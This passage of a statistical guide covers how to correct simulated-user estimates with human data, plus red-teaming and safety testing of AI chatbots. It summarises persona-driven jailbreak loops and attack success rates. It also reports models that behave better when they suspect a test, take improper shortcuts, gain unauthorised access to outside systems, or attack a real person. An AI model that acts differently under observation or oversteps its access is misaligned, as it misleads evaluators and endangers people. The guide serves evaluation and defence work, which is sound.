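$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i}_{\text{humans: } 52\%} + \lambda\Biggl(\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat y_j}_{\text{all runs: } 75\%} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat y_i}_{\text{paired runs: } 74\%}\Biggr)$$

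Here $y_i$ is a human outcome, $\hat y_i$ is the simulated outcome for the same case, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $N$ is the number of other runs. With λ = 1, the result is again 53%.

Both averages in brackets describe simulated users, so if the pairs and the other runs come from the same population, the averages differ only by chance. The adjustment is then zero on average, and the estimate is centred on the true human rate whatever the value of λ. The adjustment can still make the estimate more precise. Simulated users did slightly worse on the paired cases than in general, which suggests that those cases were a little harder than usual. If they were also harder for people, the human average of 52% is probably a little too low.

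### Why full weight can make things worse

How much the adjustment helps depends on how often the simulated and real users agree case by case. Suppose they disagree in 80 pairs, or 40% of the total. Since the simulated users had 44 more successes, the simulated user alone must have succeeded in 62 of those pairs and the real user alone in 18.

With λ = 1, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y - \hat y)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}{N} = \frac{0.40 - 0.22^2}{200} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{10{,}000}.$$

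The 95% margin of error is about 8.3 points, nearly all of it from the 200 pairs, which alone would give 8.2. Using the 200 humans without any simulation gives a margin of 6.9 points, so the company would have paid for 10,000 runs and gotten a less precise answer.

The real user succeeded in 58% of the cases where the simulated user succeeded (86 of 148) and in 35% of the cases where the simulated user failed (18 of 52). A simulated success therefore raises the chance of a human success by 23 percentage points, which is the slope (0.23) from a regression of human outcomes on simulated ones. A weight of 1 treats that increase as 100 points. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a randomised experiment, a weight of 1 reduces the variance in both groups only if the slope is at least one half in each.

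Tuning means choosing the λ that minimizes the variance. That λ is the slope divided by $1 + n/N$, which is again about 0.23 in the example.

| Estimate | Success rate | 95% margin | Precision equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 75.0% | 0.8 points | Not comparable, because it is biased |
| 200 humans alone | 52.0% | 6.9 points | 200 people |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 53.0% | 8.3 points | 140 people |
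| Corrected, λ = 0.23 | 52.2% | 6.8 points | 209 people |

If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the human ones, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would be the plain human average. Tuning λ therefore keeps a useless simulation from making the estimate worse, apart from a small error added by estimating λ.

### What the correction assumes

The pairs and the other runs must come from the same population of users, tasks and system versions. Suppose the 200 volunteers are more used to AI than most customers, and the simulation overstates success by 22 points for them but by 35 points for everyone else. The corrected rate would then be too high for the customers, and the interval around it would not account for this error. Weights can correct for a difference between the sample and the population only if the team has measured it.

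The team also can't train the simulator on the people it uses for the correction. If it did, the simulated users might reproduce the 52% exactly on the paired cases and still succeed 75% of the time elsewhere. The measured error would be zero, and with λ = 1 the "corrected" rate would still be 75%. Picking the prompt that best matches the 200 pairs can cause a milder form of this problem. It's fine for the model to have seen similar tasks in training, as long as it hasn't learned from these users' results.

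A team with human data therefore has to divide it between improving the simulator and correcting its estimates. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested several divisions of 1,000 human responses from a US diet survey. Of these, bias was lowest with 200 responses used to train the simulator and 800 used for the correction.

Finally, the sample needs enough pairs, because the usual confidence intervals are reliable only in fairly large samples. The pairs should also be independent. If 50 people each attempt four tasks, the team has 200 pairs from only 50 people, and treating those pairs as independent will make the margin of error too narrow.

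### Two relatives

Design-based supervised learning starts from the simulated average and subtracts an estimate of its error. The estimate comes from cases that pair a simulated user with a real person, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. For a simple average and a simple random sample, this is the same as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1. The weighting is useful when a team deliberately recruits some groups at a higher rate. Suppose 1,000 of a team's 10,000 simulated users represent people over 70. The team recruits real counterparts for 10% of these users and 1% of the rest, which gives 100 older and 90 younger people. If the simulation overstates success by 40 points for older users and 20 for younger ones, the unweighted average error in this sample is about 31 points, while the weighted average is 22, the correct figure for all 10,000 users.

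Plug-in bias correction, which Hullman and colleagues describe from work by Ludwig and colleagues, uses the pairs to model the simulation's error. The team might find that the simulation overstates success by 10 points on easy tasks and 34 on hard ones. The team would then subtract the predicted error from each simulated outcome. If 70% of the product's tasks are hard, the average correction is about 27 points, even if only half of the paired tasks were hard. This works only if the error model is right. If the error depends on something else, such as whether the user is in a hurry, and hurried users are more common in the product than in the pairs, the correction will be wrong.

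Both λ and the simplest error models assume a straight-line relationship between simulated and human outcomes. This assumption wastes information if, for example, simulated ratings bunch near the top of the scale. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) transforms the predictions before applying the correction and reports improvements over earlier methods on four real datasets.

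For most product teams, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is the sensible default. It needs no model of the simulation's error, and it falls back on the human data when the simulation is poor.

### How many people a simulation is worth

Effective sample size is the number of people who would give the same precision without a simulation. For an average, it follows from the variance of the estimate:

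$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\,\sigma_{y\hat y} + \lambda^2\sigma_{\hat y}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_{\hat y}^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}^2$ are the variances of the human and simulated outcomes and $\sigma_{y\hat y}$ is their covariance. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_{y\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}^2}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}.$$

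Putting this back into the variance, and writing $\rho$ for the correlation between human and simulated outcomes, gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\frac{N}{N+n}\right), \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{N+n}}.$$

The correlation in the example is about 0.21, so the corrected estimate from 200 people is about as precise as an estimate from 209 people without the simulation. Adding any number of runs would leave that figure at about 209. With a correlation of 0.8, the same 200 people would be equivalent to about 537.

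Weak simulations add very little because the correlation is squared. A correlation of 0.3 increases the effective sample size by at most 10%, and doubling it requires a correlation of 0.71. The average error doesn't appear in the formula, so a simulation that overstates everyone's rating by 20 points but ranks people correctly is more useful than one that matches the average but gets individual ratings wrong.

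Yes-or-no outcomes also limit the correlation. If simulated users succeed 74% of the time and people 52%, it can't exceed 0.62, even if every person who succeeds has a simulated counterpart who also succeeds. To get closer to 0.8, the simulation would have to produce a graded score. Arbour and colleagues recommend using predicted probabilities, which a team can estimate by averaging several runs for the same person. If two runs for one person correlate at 0.5, averaging ten would raise the correlation with the human outcome from 0.21 to 0.28, making the 200 people equivalent to about 216. That is a gain of seven people over single runs, and it would take about 100,000 runs because the team would have to average ten for each of the 10,000 profiles as well as the 200 pairs.

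### The gains found so far

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating language-model predictions as "potentially informative observations" alongside a gold-standard human sample. They combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. Hullman and colleagues report that this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

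Krsteski and colleagues used much smaller human samples of 100 answers to each of three US survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They simulated the rest of the respondents in four ways. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by between 35% and 86%, depending on the method. Tuned correction reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. It also raised the effective sample size in every case, by 1% to 14%, whereas fixing λ at 1 lowered it in every case, by 14% to 73%. The tuned weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the simulations had only a small influence on the corrected estimates.

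Studies from 2026 mostly found gains of the same order.

| Study | What it estimated | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues | Effects on moral decisions | Up to 13% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | Averages for three survey questions | 1% to 14% |
| Wei and Zhu, language models | Averages for 83 survey questions | 2.6% to 2.8% on average |
| Wei and Zhu, statistical models | The same | 6.5% to 12.2% on average |
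| Wang and colleagues | 12 experimental effects | 7.2% at best |
| Lowe and colleagues | Effect of free access on citations | Nearly 50% at best |

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combined two large US surveys with census-type records of more than three million people. Ordinary statistical models trained on survey answers helped about three times as much as the best language models. For a few outcomes, such as self-rated health, the gain reached about 35%.

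Language models did better relative to statistical models when there was little data to train on. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.44, about as well as those of a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. So here too, a company with logs of past users should try a statistical model first.

A survey's "effective sample size" is easily confused with a language model's "equivalent sample size". *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines equivalent sample size as the number of training cases an algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model. A model can have an equivalent sample size of 1,000 and still add little to a survey. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, they increase the effective sample size by about 24%, so a survey of 200 people would gain the equivalent of 48 more.

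### Randomised experiments

The manager's claim about the warning concerns a difference between two groups, which makes it harder for the simulation to improve the estimate. To make the estimate more precise, the simulation has to predict which people *within* each group are more likely than the others to accept a wrong answer. Simulated and real users may both accept fewer wrong answers when they see a warning, but that similarity doesn't add precision.

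In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation for 12 classic behavioural effects, using digital twins built from more than 500 answers per person. The median was 0.028. In a study of framing, the twins came close to the human effect (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but their correlation with people within each group was 0.003, so they were no use for reducing the human sample. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the effect wrong. Even at that correlation, 100 people plus unlimited twins would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 107 people.

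Wang and colleagues also asked whether the twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. This would take a correlation of about 0.32, which none of the 12 effects reached. They then tried a more favourable topic, what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other, where knowing someone's party should help. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22. A newer version of Qwen matched the human averages better than its predecessor, but its correlation was slightly lower.

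Better analysis can safely use the information in the predictions, but it can't add to it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive a family of estimators that stay unbiased in randomised experiments, even with small samples. One version gives each group its own λ, which helps if the simulation predicts people's behaviour well without a warning and badly with one. Another uses the model to predict each additional person's behaviour under both conditions, then takes the difference. This reduces noise because differences in how trusting people generally are largely cancel out.

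Their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), shows how to divide a budget. With $5,000, at $5 per person and one cent per prediction, the program recommends recruiting 970 people and generating predictions for 7,500 others. The expected precision is equivalent to recruiting about 1,900 people, though the whole budget would pay for only 1,000. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the example's data by computer, with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 in the two groups. With the correlation of 0.21 in our example, the same division would be equivalent to recruiting about 1,010 people, hardly better than spending everything on recruitment.

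Arbour and colleagues argue that experimenters can add the prediction to an ordinary regression, as they would add age or past usage, without needing a new estimator. Suppose real users who see the warning accept wrong answers 6 percentage points less often than those who don't. Predictions based only on what the company knew beforehand put the acceptance rate without a warning at 43% for the first group and 39% for the second. By chance, the warning group got more trusting people. If the slope on the prediction is 0.25, the regression subtracts a quarter of this 4-point difference, which changes the estimated effect from −6 to −7 points. If the predictions are useless, the slope is close to zero and the estimate barely changes.

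They tried this on a large set of survey experiments, an email marketing test and an experiment on a technology platform, and describe the gains as "real if modest". Ordinary background data may help more. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social experiments in which such data reduced the variance by a median of about 25%, equivalent to adding a third more participants. So the company should adjust for what it already knows about its users before paying for simulated ones.

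The largest gain came from a study that didn't simulate people. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) reanalysed a trial in which some scientific papers were free to read and others were not. They showed GPT-4o mini pairs of abstracts and asked questions such as which paper would get more citations and which was more creative. They then used the number of times the model chose each paper as a covariate. In one setting, the gain in precision was equivalent to having nearly 50% more papers. Most of the improvement came from turning text into numbers that a regression could use. For the warning, the equivalent would be to have a model read each user's earlier conversations and compare how carefully users check answers. That may well be more useful than simulating those users, though nobody seems to have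 tested it on reliance.

### Subgroups and new versions

A correction that is right on average can be far off for a subgroup. Suppose 20 of the 200 real users are over 70, and seven of them succeed (35%), compared with 97 of the 180 younger users (54%). If simulated users succeed 74% of the time in both groups, subtracting the overall error of 22 points gives 52% for the older users, well above the observed 35%. The team needs a separate correction for them, but with only 20 people, the interval for their success rate runs from about 18% to 57%. The simulation can't narrow that interval much, because with fewer than about 25 pairs, estimating λ typically adds more noise than a correlation of 0.21 removes.

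Krsteski and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied one correction to a whole diet survey. The bias fell in six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women, who were about half the sample. A claim about a group therefore needs enough pairs from that group, chosen before the study starts.

The correction also applies to only one version of the assistant. The next release might follow precise instructions better, raising simulated success from 75% to 85%. Subtracting the old error of 22 points would give 63%. But if only simulated users write such precise instructions, real users may still succeed just 52% of the time. The error would then have grown from 22 to 33 points, and only new human data could reveal it. Even with another 200 pairs, a team could reliably detect only a change in the error of about 17 points or more. A team therefore can't keep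 using the old correction just because a small check finds no significant change. Changing the language model behind the simulated users causes the same problem.

Wang and colleagues measured each model's error among the participants in the study of partisan views, then used it to correct predictions for people in a different dataset. For five of six models, the corrected results approached those of the original participants as the number of human answers grew to 500, but for Llama 4 Scout they stayed about 29 points away. The second group had never answered these questions, so we can't tell from the data whether the two groups really differ or the correction failed.

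### When is it worth the trouble?

Hullman and colleagues' concern that the human data alone may be enough plainly applies to our example. A release decision is unlikely to depend on whether the margin is 6.9 or 6.8 points. At $5 per person and one cent per run, the company would also spend $100 on simulation to save about $40 on recruitment.

A small gain in precision can be worthwhile when participants are expensive to recruit. If a medical study needs 1,000 patients at $200 each, a 10% gain in effective sample size would let it recruit 91 fewer patients and save about $18,000, while the predictions would cost a few hundred dollars. Wei and Zhu add that many researchers use the same public surveys, so a small gain can improve thousands of estimates without more interviews. Hullman and colleagues find the case strongest in high-stakes fields with tight budgets, such as health.

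This is a good argument for large, costly studies, but it doesn't always apply when people are hard to find. If a company can recruit only 20 oncology pharmacists, more precision would be very valuable, but 20 pairs are too few to tune λ well. A prediction rule fixed in advance from earlier studies might help if the new pharmacists resemble those in the earlier studies.

A pilot can give a rough idea of how closely simulated answers track human ones, but 50 pairs of answers with a correlation of 0.21 have a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.46, so the simulation might add nothing to the effective sample size or as much as 27%. Data from past studies can narrow this range. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier pairs of human and simulated answers to predict which new questions need the most human respondents. *Power Analysis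 for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning the sample size. Until a team has data from past studies, it should recruit as many people as it would need without the simulation and not count on any gain from it.

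## Red-team testing of the AI system and of the simulation

A sample of 200 real users can correct a simulated average, but if a harm affects one user in 10,000, the sample has about a 2% chance of including a case. Teams therefore use red-teaming to look for rare harms. They search for users and situations in which the AI system does harm, and they separately test the simulation by trying to show that it would miss such harm. A team that tests only the AI system might find and fix 30 failures in its medical chatbot without knowing whether there were 35 or 300 in total.

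### Personas, programs and people

Automated red-teaming usually runs as a loop, which *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes in an overview of the field. One language model writes an attack, another judges the system's response, and the first model uses that judgment to revise its attack and try again. This is cheaper than paying a panel of experts.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added simulated people to such a loop. A language model rewrote each of up to 150 harmful requests as a particular person might put it. Some personas were red-teaming experts with a motive, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users. The table gives averages over six target models. Variety is higher when the rewritten requests share fewer words.

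| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | About 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Experts generated to suit each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Ordinary users generated to suit each request | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Deng and colleagues suggest that an explicit goal makes attacks succeed more often, while everyday details make them more varied. This is plausible, but the expert and ordinary personas differed in both respects, so the study can't separate the two effects. An earlier version of *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, 2025) reported improvements of up to 144.1%, but the averages in the table range from a 13% fall to a 68% rise. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the responses and was one of the six targets.

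*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual approaches across 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on a public training platform. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, but when people succeeded manually, they were typically about five times faster. Automation had the largest advantage on challenges that called for systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative thinking. Participants who can automate an attack may also be more skilled, which could explain part of the difference.

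*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons to be careful with such figures. Open competitions mix experts with beginners, so the average human success rate understates what an expert can do. Programs also often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so a program with a low success rate per attempt can still search efficiently. A team choosing between methods would do better to count the distinct failures each one finds per day or per thousand dollars.

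People and programs can also red-team together. Deng and colleagues had 11 industry practitioners write their own personas and edit the attacks that a model generated from them. The practitioners averaged 17 actions in about 50 minutes, far slower than a program, but each found some of the results surprising. For example, one product designer's self-description led to a request for a speech against accessibility work, and the target model complied. Practitioners were more willing to explore harmful content through an invented character than in the first person.

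All these searches target misuse. A medical chatbot can also harm someone who uses it as intended, and simulated users are well suited to finding such cases. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), simulated patients talked to AI counsellors. Some patients got worse after poor care, and others became trapped in exchanges that fed their delusions. Plain ChatGPT was often safer than models instructed to use motivational interviewing, a counselling method. Single-message attacks would miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic made a similar criticism of single-prompt tests in November 2026.

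The mental-health study goes too far in concluding that simulation should be the primary way to evaluate such systems. Clinicians rated the simulated patients' realism significantly above neutral, but those ratings don't show that real patients would get worse in the same conversations, or as often.

### A proposal for three tiers

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose a way to divide this work among simulations, experts and monitoring. They argue that developers test AI systems as if every user were a typical adult. Their alternative is a matrix of six life stages and five factors that affect how a system's behaviour turns into harm. These factors include how well users understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, and how much money or medical authority they control. Organisations independent of the developer would then test in three tiers:

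1. Simulated users probe the system continuously. The testers define them by the five factors instead of by demographics, for example as someone who misunderstands AI but controls their own savings.
2. Human experts investigate what the simulation flags. Child psychologists cover the early life stages and specialists in ageing cover the last.
3. Monitoring after release compares each age group with its own baseline.

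The proposal measures coverage as the share of cells in the matrix that have a test, a baseline and an alert threshold. Nobody has yet tried the scheme as a whole. Williams and Scurrell describe the factors as hypotheses and leave the question of whether each tier catches different failures to future research.

The link between the first two tiers looks like a weakness. If experts only investigate what the simulation flags, they will never see the harms it misses. A team that adopts the scheme should also give its experts time to search on their own. Full coverage wouldn't prove safety, since a cell counts as covered even if its test is poor.

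### What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates a quantity defined by a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, and what resources they can use. This quantity is different from the rate at which users will come to harm, though the two are easy to confuse. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the quantities behind them can be meaningfully compared and each rate measures its quantity well.

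The attacker's effort is part of that definition. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. If the attack is tried 90 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 60%, although the system is no weaker. The result also depends on how the 1% is distributed across requests. If attempts succeed 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the others, the average is still 1%, but with 90 attempts at each request, the attack succeeds at least once on only 42% of requests.

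Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack, which used languages with little training data, had a success rate of 96.0% when a judge checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers looked at the 50 selected responses from one target model and found that 31 had translated the request instead of answering it. Another comparison showed one attack leading a second by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailing it by 50 when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

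To estimate harm in deployment from such a rate, a team needs to know how many users would behave like the attacker. Suppose one user in 10,000 tries the 1% attack, making up to five attempts. About 5% of them succeed, or roughly 5 per million users. Now suppose a fault affects one ordinary user in 1,000 without any attack. That 0.1% rate would look trivial next to an attack success rate of 60%, but it means about 1,000 affected users per million. The 5 successful attacks may still matter more if each could do great damage, so the team has to weigh both frequency and severity.

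### Planting known faults

Testers can find out directly what a simulation misses by running it on a system with planted faults. Someone outside the testing team makes 20 altered copies of the medical chatbot, each with one fault. In one copy, the chatbot recommends an adult dose if the user mentions only late in the conversation that the patient is a child. In another, it forgets a medicine the user named earlier. The testers run their usual simulation on every copy without knowing what the faults are. If they catch 14 of the 20, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take around 80 faults.

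The set should also include unaltered copies. If the testers report problems in most of those too, some of the 14 catches may be luck.

The six missed faults deserve more attention than the percentage. In the case of the child's dose, perhaps no simulated parent mentioned the child late in the conversation, and the team would need to fix the simulated users. If a parent did mention the child and received the wrong dose, then the model judging the transcript did not flag the error, and the team would fix that model instead.

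The 70% applies only to faults like the planted ones. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful synthetic attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. The company should therefore base many of the faults it plants on complaints, incident reports and human trials. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues, for example, suggests faults that appear only when a patient leaves out a symptom.

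### Removing, exaggerating and adding users

Removing one archetype at a time shows what each contributes. Suppose the simulation finds 30 distinct failures, of which 12 appear only with trusting users, 2 only with sceptical users, none only with hurried users, and 16 with more than one archetype. Without the hurried users, the team would have found the same 30 failures. Hurried people may cause no failures of their own, but it is at least as likely that the simulated ones aren't acting hurried.

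To test whether the hurried-user archetype is too mild, the team can exaggerate it, so that these users write three-word messages, read only the first sentence of each answer and leave after two replies. If new failures appear, the original version was too mild to expose them. The team can then check the company's logs to see whether real users ever go that far.

Rates of harm, like the effect of the warning, depend on each archetype's share of the population, so the team can exaggerate that share too. If 15% of users are trusting, and dangerous advice reaches 0.5% of them and 0.02% of everyone else, the overall rate is about 0.09%. A claim that the rate is below 0.1% would be false if more than about 17% of users were trusting.

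None of this reveals a kind of user that nobody on the team has imagined. Williams and Scurrell call this the "familiarity blind spot", where adult technical professionals test for the failures they can imagine. In the study by Deng and colleagues, ten of the 11 practitioners wrote a persona based on themselves, including hobbies such as cooking, hiking or video games. Personas written by a safety team are likewise likely to resemble its members.

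It makes sense, then, to ask people who meet the users, such as pharmacists, carers and staff who handle complaints. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile for a condition they knew well. They then interviewed four simulated versions of that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which simulator had produced which version. One evaluator called it a valuable safety check when a simulated patient asked to leave and sit alone "before I lose control". A product team might not have thought to test how its chatbot responds to such a request.

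Outsiders should describe what a user does as well as who the user is, because the team can search its transcripts for behaviour. If 12 outsiders each propose one behaviour and 5 of those behaviours appear in no transcript, the team has 5 simulated users to add. It also has reason to think more are missing, so it should keep asking new outsiders until most of the users they propose are already in the simulation.

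### Checking for leaked answers

A simulation can also miss harm when the modeller gives the simulated users too much information. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes simulated customers who state their full name, email address, order number and order date at once, whereas a real customer might only give a first name and ask for help with a return. A simulated patient can reveal far more if the modeller puts the diagnosis or the correct course of action in its prompt, when only the model judging the conversation needs that information.

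Testers can add a harmless invented detail, such as the name of a fictional clinic, to the part of the prompt that the simulated patient shouldn't volunteer, and count how often the patient mentions it unasked. A more telling check is to rerun the same cases with patients who mention only their main complaint and reveal other symptoms when the chatbot asks about them. If dangerous advice rises from 2% of conversations to 9%, the original simulation was missing more than three quarters of the dangerous advice.

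### When the AI system recognises a test

The company's chatbot may treat simulated users differently from real ones, but only if it can detect some difference between them, and usually there is one. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators compared a real and a simulated conversation based on the same user profile. They identified the human one more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the user was played by a simulator the researchers had trained for the purpose.

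An AI system may recognise a simulation that fools people, because it may pick up on patterns they miss. When Phan and colleagues used a language model as the judge, it told real and simulated conversations apart about 89% of the time, even with the best of their simulators. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model scored 998 real messages and simulated versions of them for how much they resembled a user's writing. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the simulated ones 2.94, with the largest difference in how they paced information. Stopping simulated users from volunteering everything at once should therefore also make the test harder to recognise.

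If a system behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, recognition doesn't affect the result. To measure the effect, researchers can run the same task with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs without such a sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative, and they come from a single task that was fairly obviously a trap. If they hold more widely, a team that tested only Fable 5.1 would have concluded that announcing a test makes little difference.

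Published figures on how often models recognize tests often leave out how that recognition affects their behavior. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't show whether the choices became safer or by how much.

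Even a clear improvement in behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing whether the models suspected a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran several models through simulated versions of a security incident. Newer models from the same developer misbehaved less, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement was real. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has written that its situation is not real. This is good advice, because in the original incident the model attacked a real person it had described as simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is much weaker evidence.

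The company can run a similar check on its chatbot. With permission, it takes 200 opening messages from real users, has the simulator write its own version of each with the same facts, and sends both to the chatbot. If the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor in 85% of the simulated cases where a doctor is needed but only 70% of the real ones, simulated tests make it look safer than it is. The difference could arise because the simulated messages are worded more clearly or because the chatbot recognises that it is being tested. Adding the same test announcement to the real messages would help to distinguish these explanations, but the simulated result is too favourable whatever the cause.

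### Bounds on rare harms

Suppose the team has fixed every failure it found and then runs 3,000 new simulated conversations without a single one. If each has the same probability $p$ of failure, the chance that all 3,000 go well is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of runs is called the rule of three. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

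The bound applies to real use only if the team draws its runs the way real use occurs. If the simulation covers a share $c$ of real use, the overall failure rate is

$$p = c\,p_{\text{covered}} + (1-c)\,p_{\text{absent}}.$$

If the simulation leaves out half of real use, the 3,000 runs bound the failure rate at 0.1% in the covered half and place no bound on it in the other half. Based on this test alone, the overall failure rate could be as high as 50.05%. Nobody would expect it to be that high, but a tighter bound has to come from other evidence. For example, if clinicians can justify assuming a failure rate of at most 1% in the missing half, the overall bound is 0.55%, more than five times the 0.1% the team would have reported.

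Repeated runs also count for less than new scenarios. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 30 repeats each, and the repeats nearly always turn out the same way, the bound is about 3%. The judge matters as well. If it flags only 70% of dangerous conversations, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.14%. (This is a share of conversations, so the team can't simply reuse the 70% from the planted faults.)

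Attacks from a red-team search don't count towards the 3,000, because the search selects attacks that are likely to cause failures. But a team can test a risky group more heavily if it keeps the results separate. If 5% of users mention chest pain, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 150 of them, and the bound on that group's failure rate is 2%. Running 1,000 conversations about chest pain without a failure would lower it to 0.3%. The team can then weight each group's results by its share of real use.

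A dangerous answer harms someone only if the user acts on it, and simulated users do not reliably predict when real users will. The cautious choice is therefore to count every dangerous answer as a harm, although this count still omits harm to people who misread a good answer.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A bound on the failure rate doesn't show how many different failures remain. Two separate searches can give an estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose simulated personas find 40 distinct failures in the chatbot and human experts find 25, of which 10 are the same. The experts found 10 of the 40 failures that the personas had found, or a quarter. If they also found about a quarter of all failures, then

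$$\hat N = \frac{40 \times 25}{10} = 100.$$

Together the searches found 55 distinct failures, so about 45 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because the searches had only 10 failures in common, and a 95% interval for the total number of failures runs from about 60 to 130.

The estimate also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a failure found by one search is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. This is rarely true, because some failures are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 failures, 50 easy and 150 hard. The personas find 30 easy and 10 hard failures, and the experts find 15 easy and 10 hard. By chance, they would share about 9 easy failures and 1 hard one. The formula would again give about 100, half the true number. When both searches tend to find the same failures, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

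The estimate can also be too high. If the experts see the personas' results and look elsewhere, the overlap might fall to 2, and the estimate would rise to 500. The searchers should therefore work without seeing each other's findings, and the team should decide beforehand what counts as the same failure. Two searches that use the same language model are unlikely to be independent, so personas and human experts make a better pair. The estimate doesn't include failures that neither search could find.

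These limits applied when Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found all four again and no others as serious, so the overlap formula gives a total of four.

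This is reassuring, but with only four known incidents, a scan that finds them all could still have a detection rate as low as about 40%. Anthropic also knew about all four before it designed the wider scan, so the scan may have been better at finding similar incidents than new kinds.

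## Testing with people and releasing in stages

The company eventually has to show the warning to people to find out whether it works. But a human study can mislead too. If 50 paid volunteers try the assistant for ten minutes and all see the warning, the company will learn little about what its customers would do over three months.

### Designing the study

Participants should belong to the group the claim is about. A test of the warning should therefore use a random sample of account holders who ask factual questions. Volunteers from a recruitment site may check answers more carefully than customers do because they know researchers are watching.

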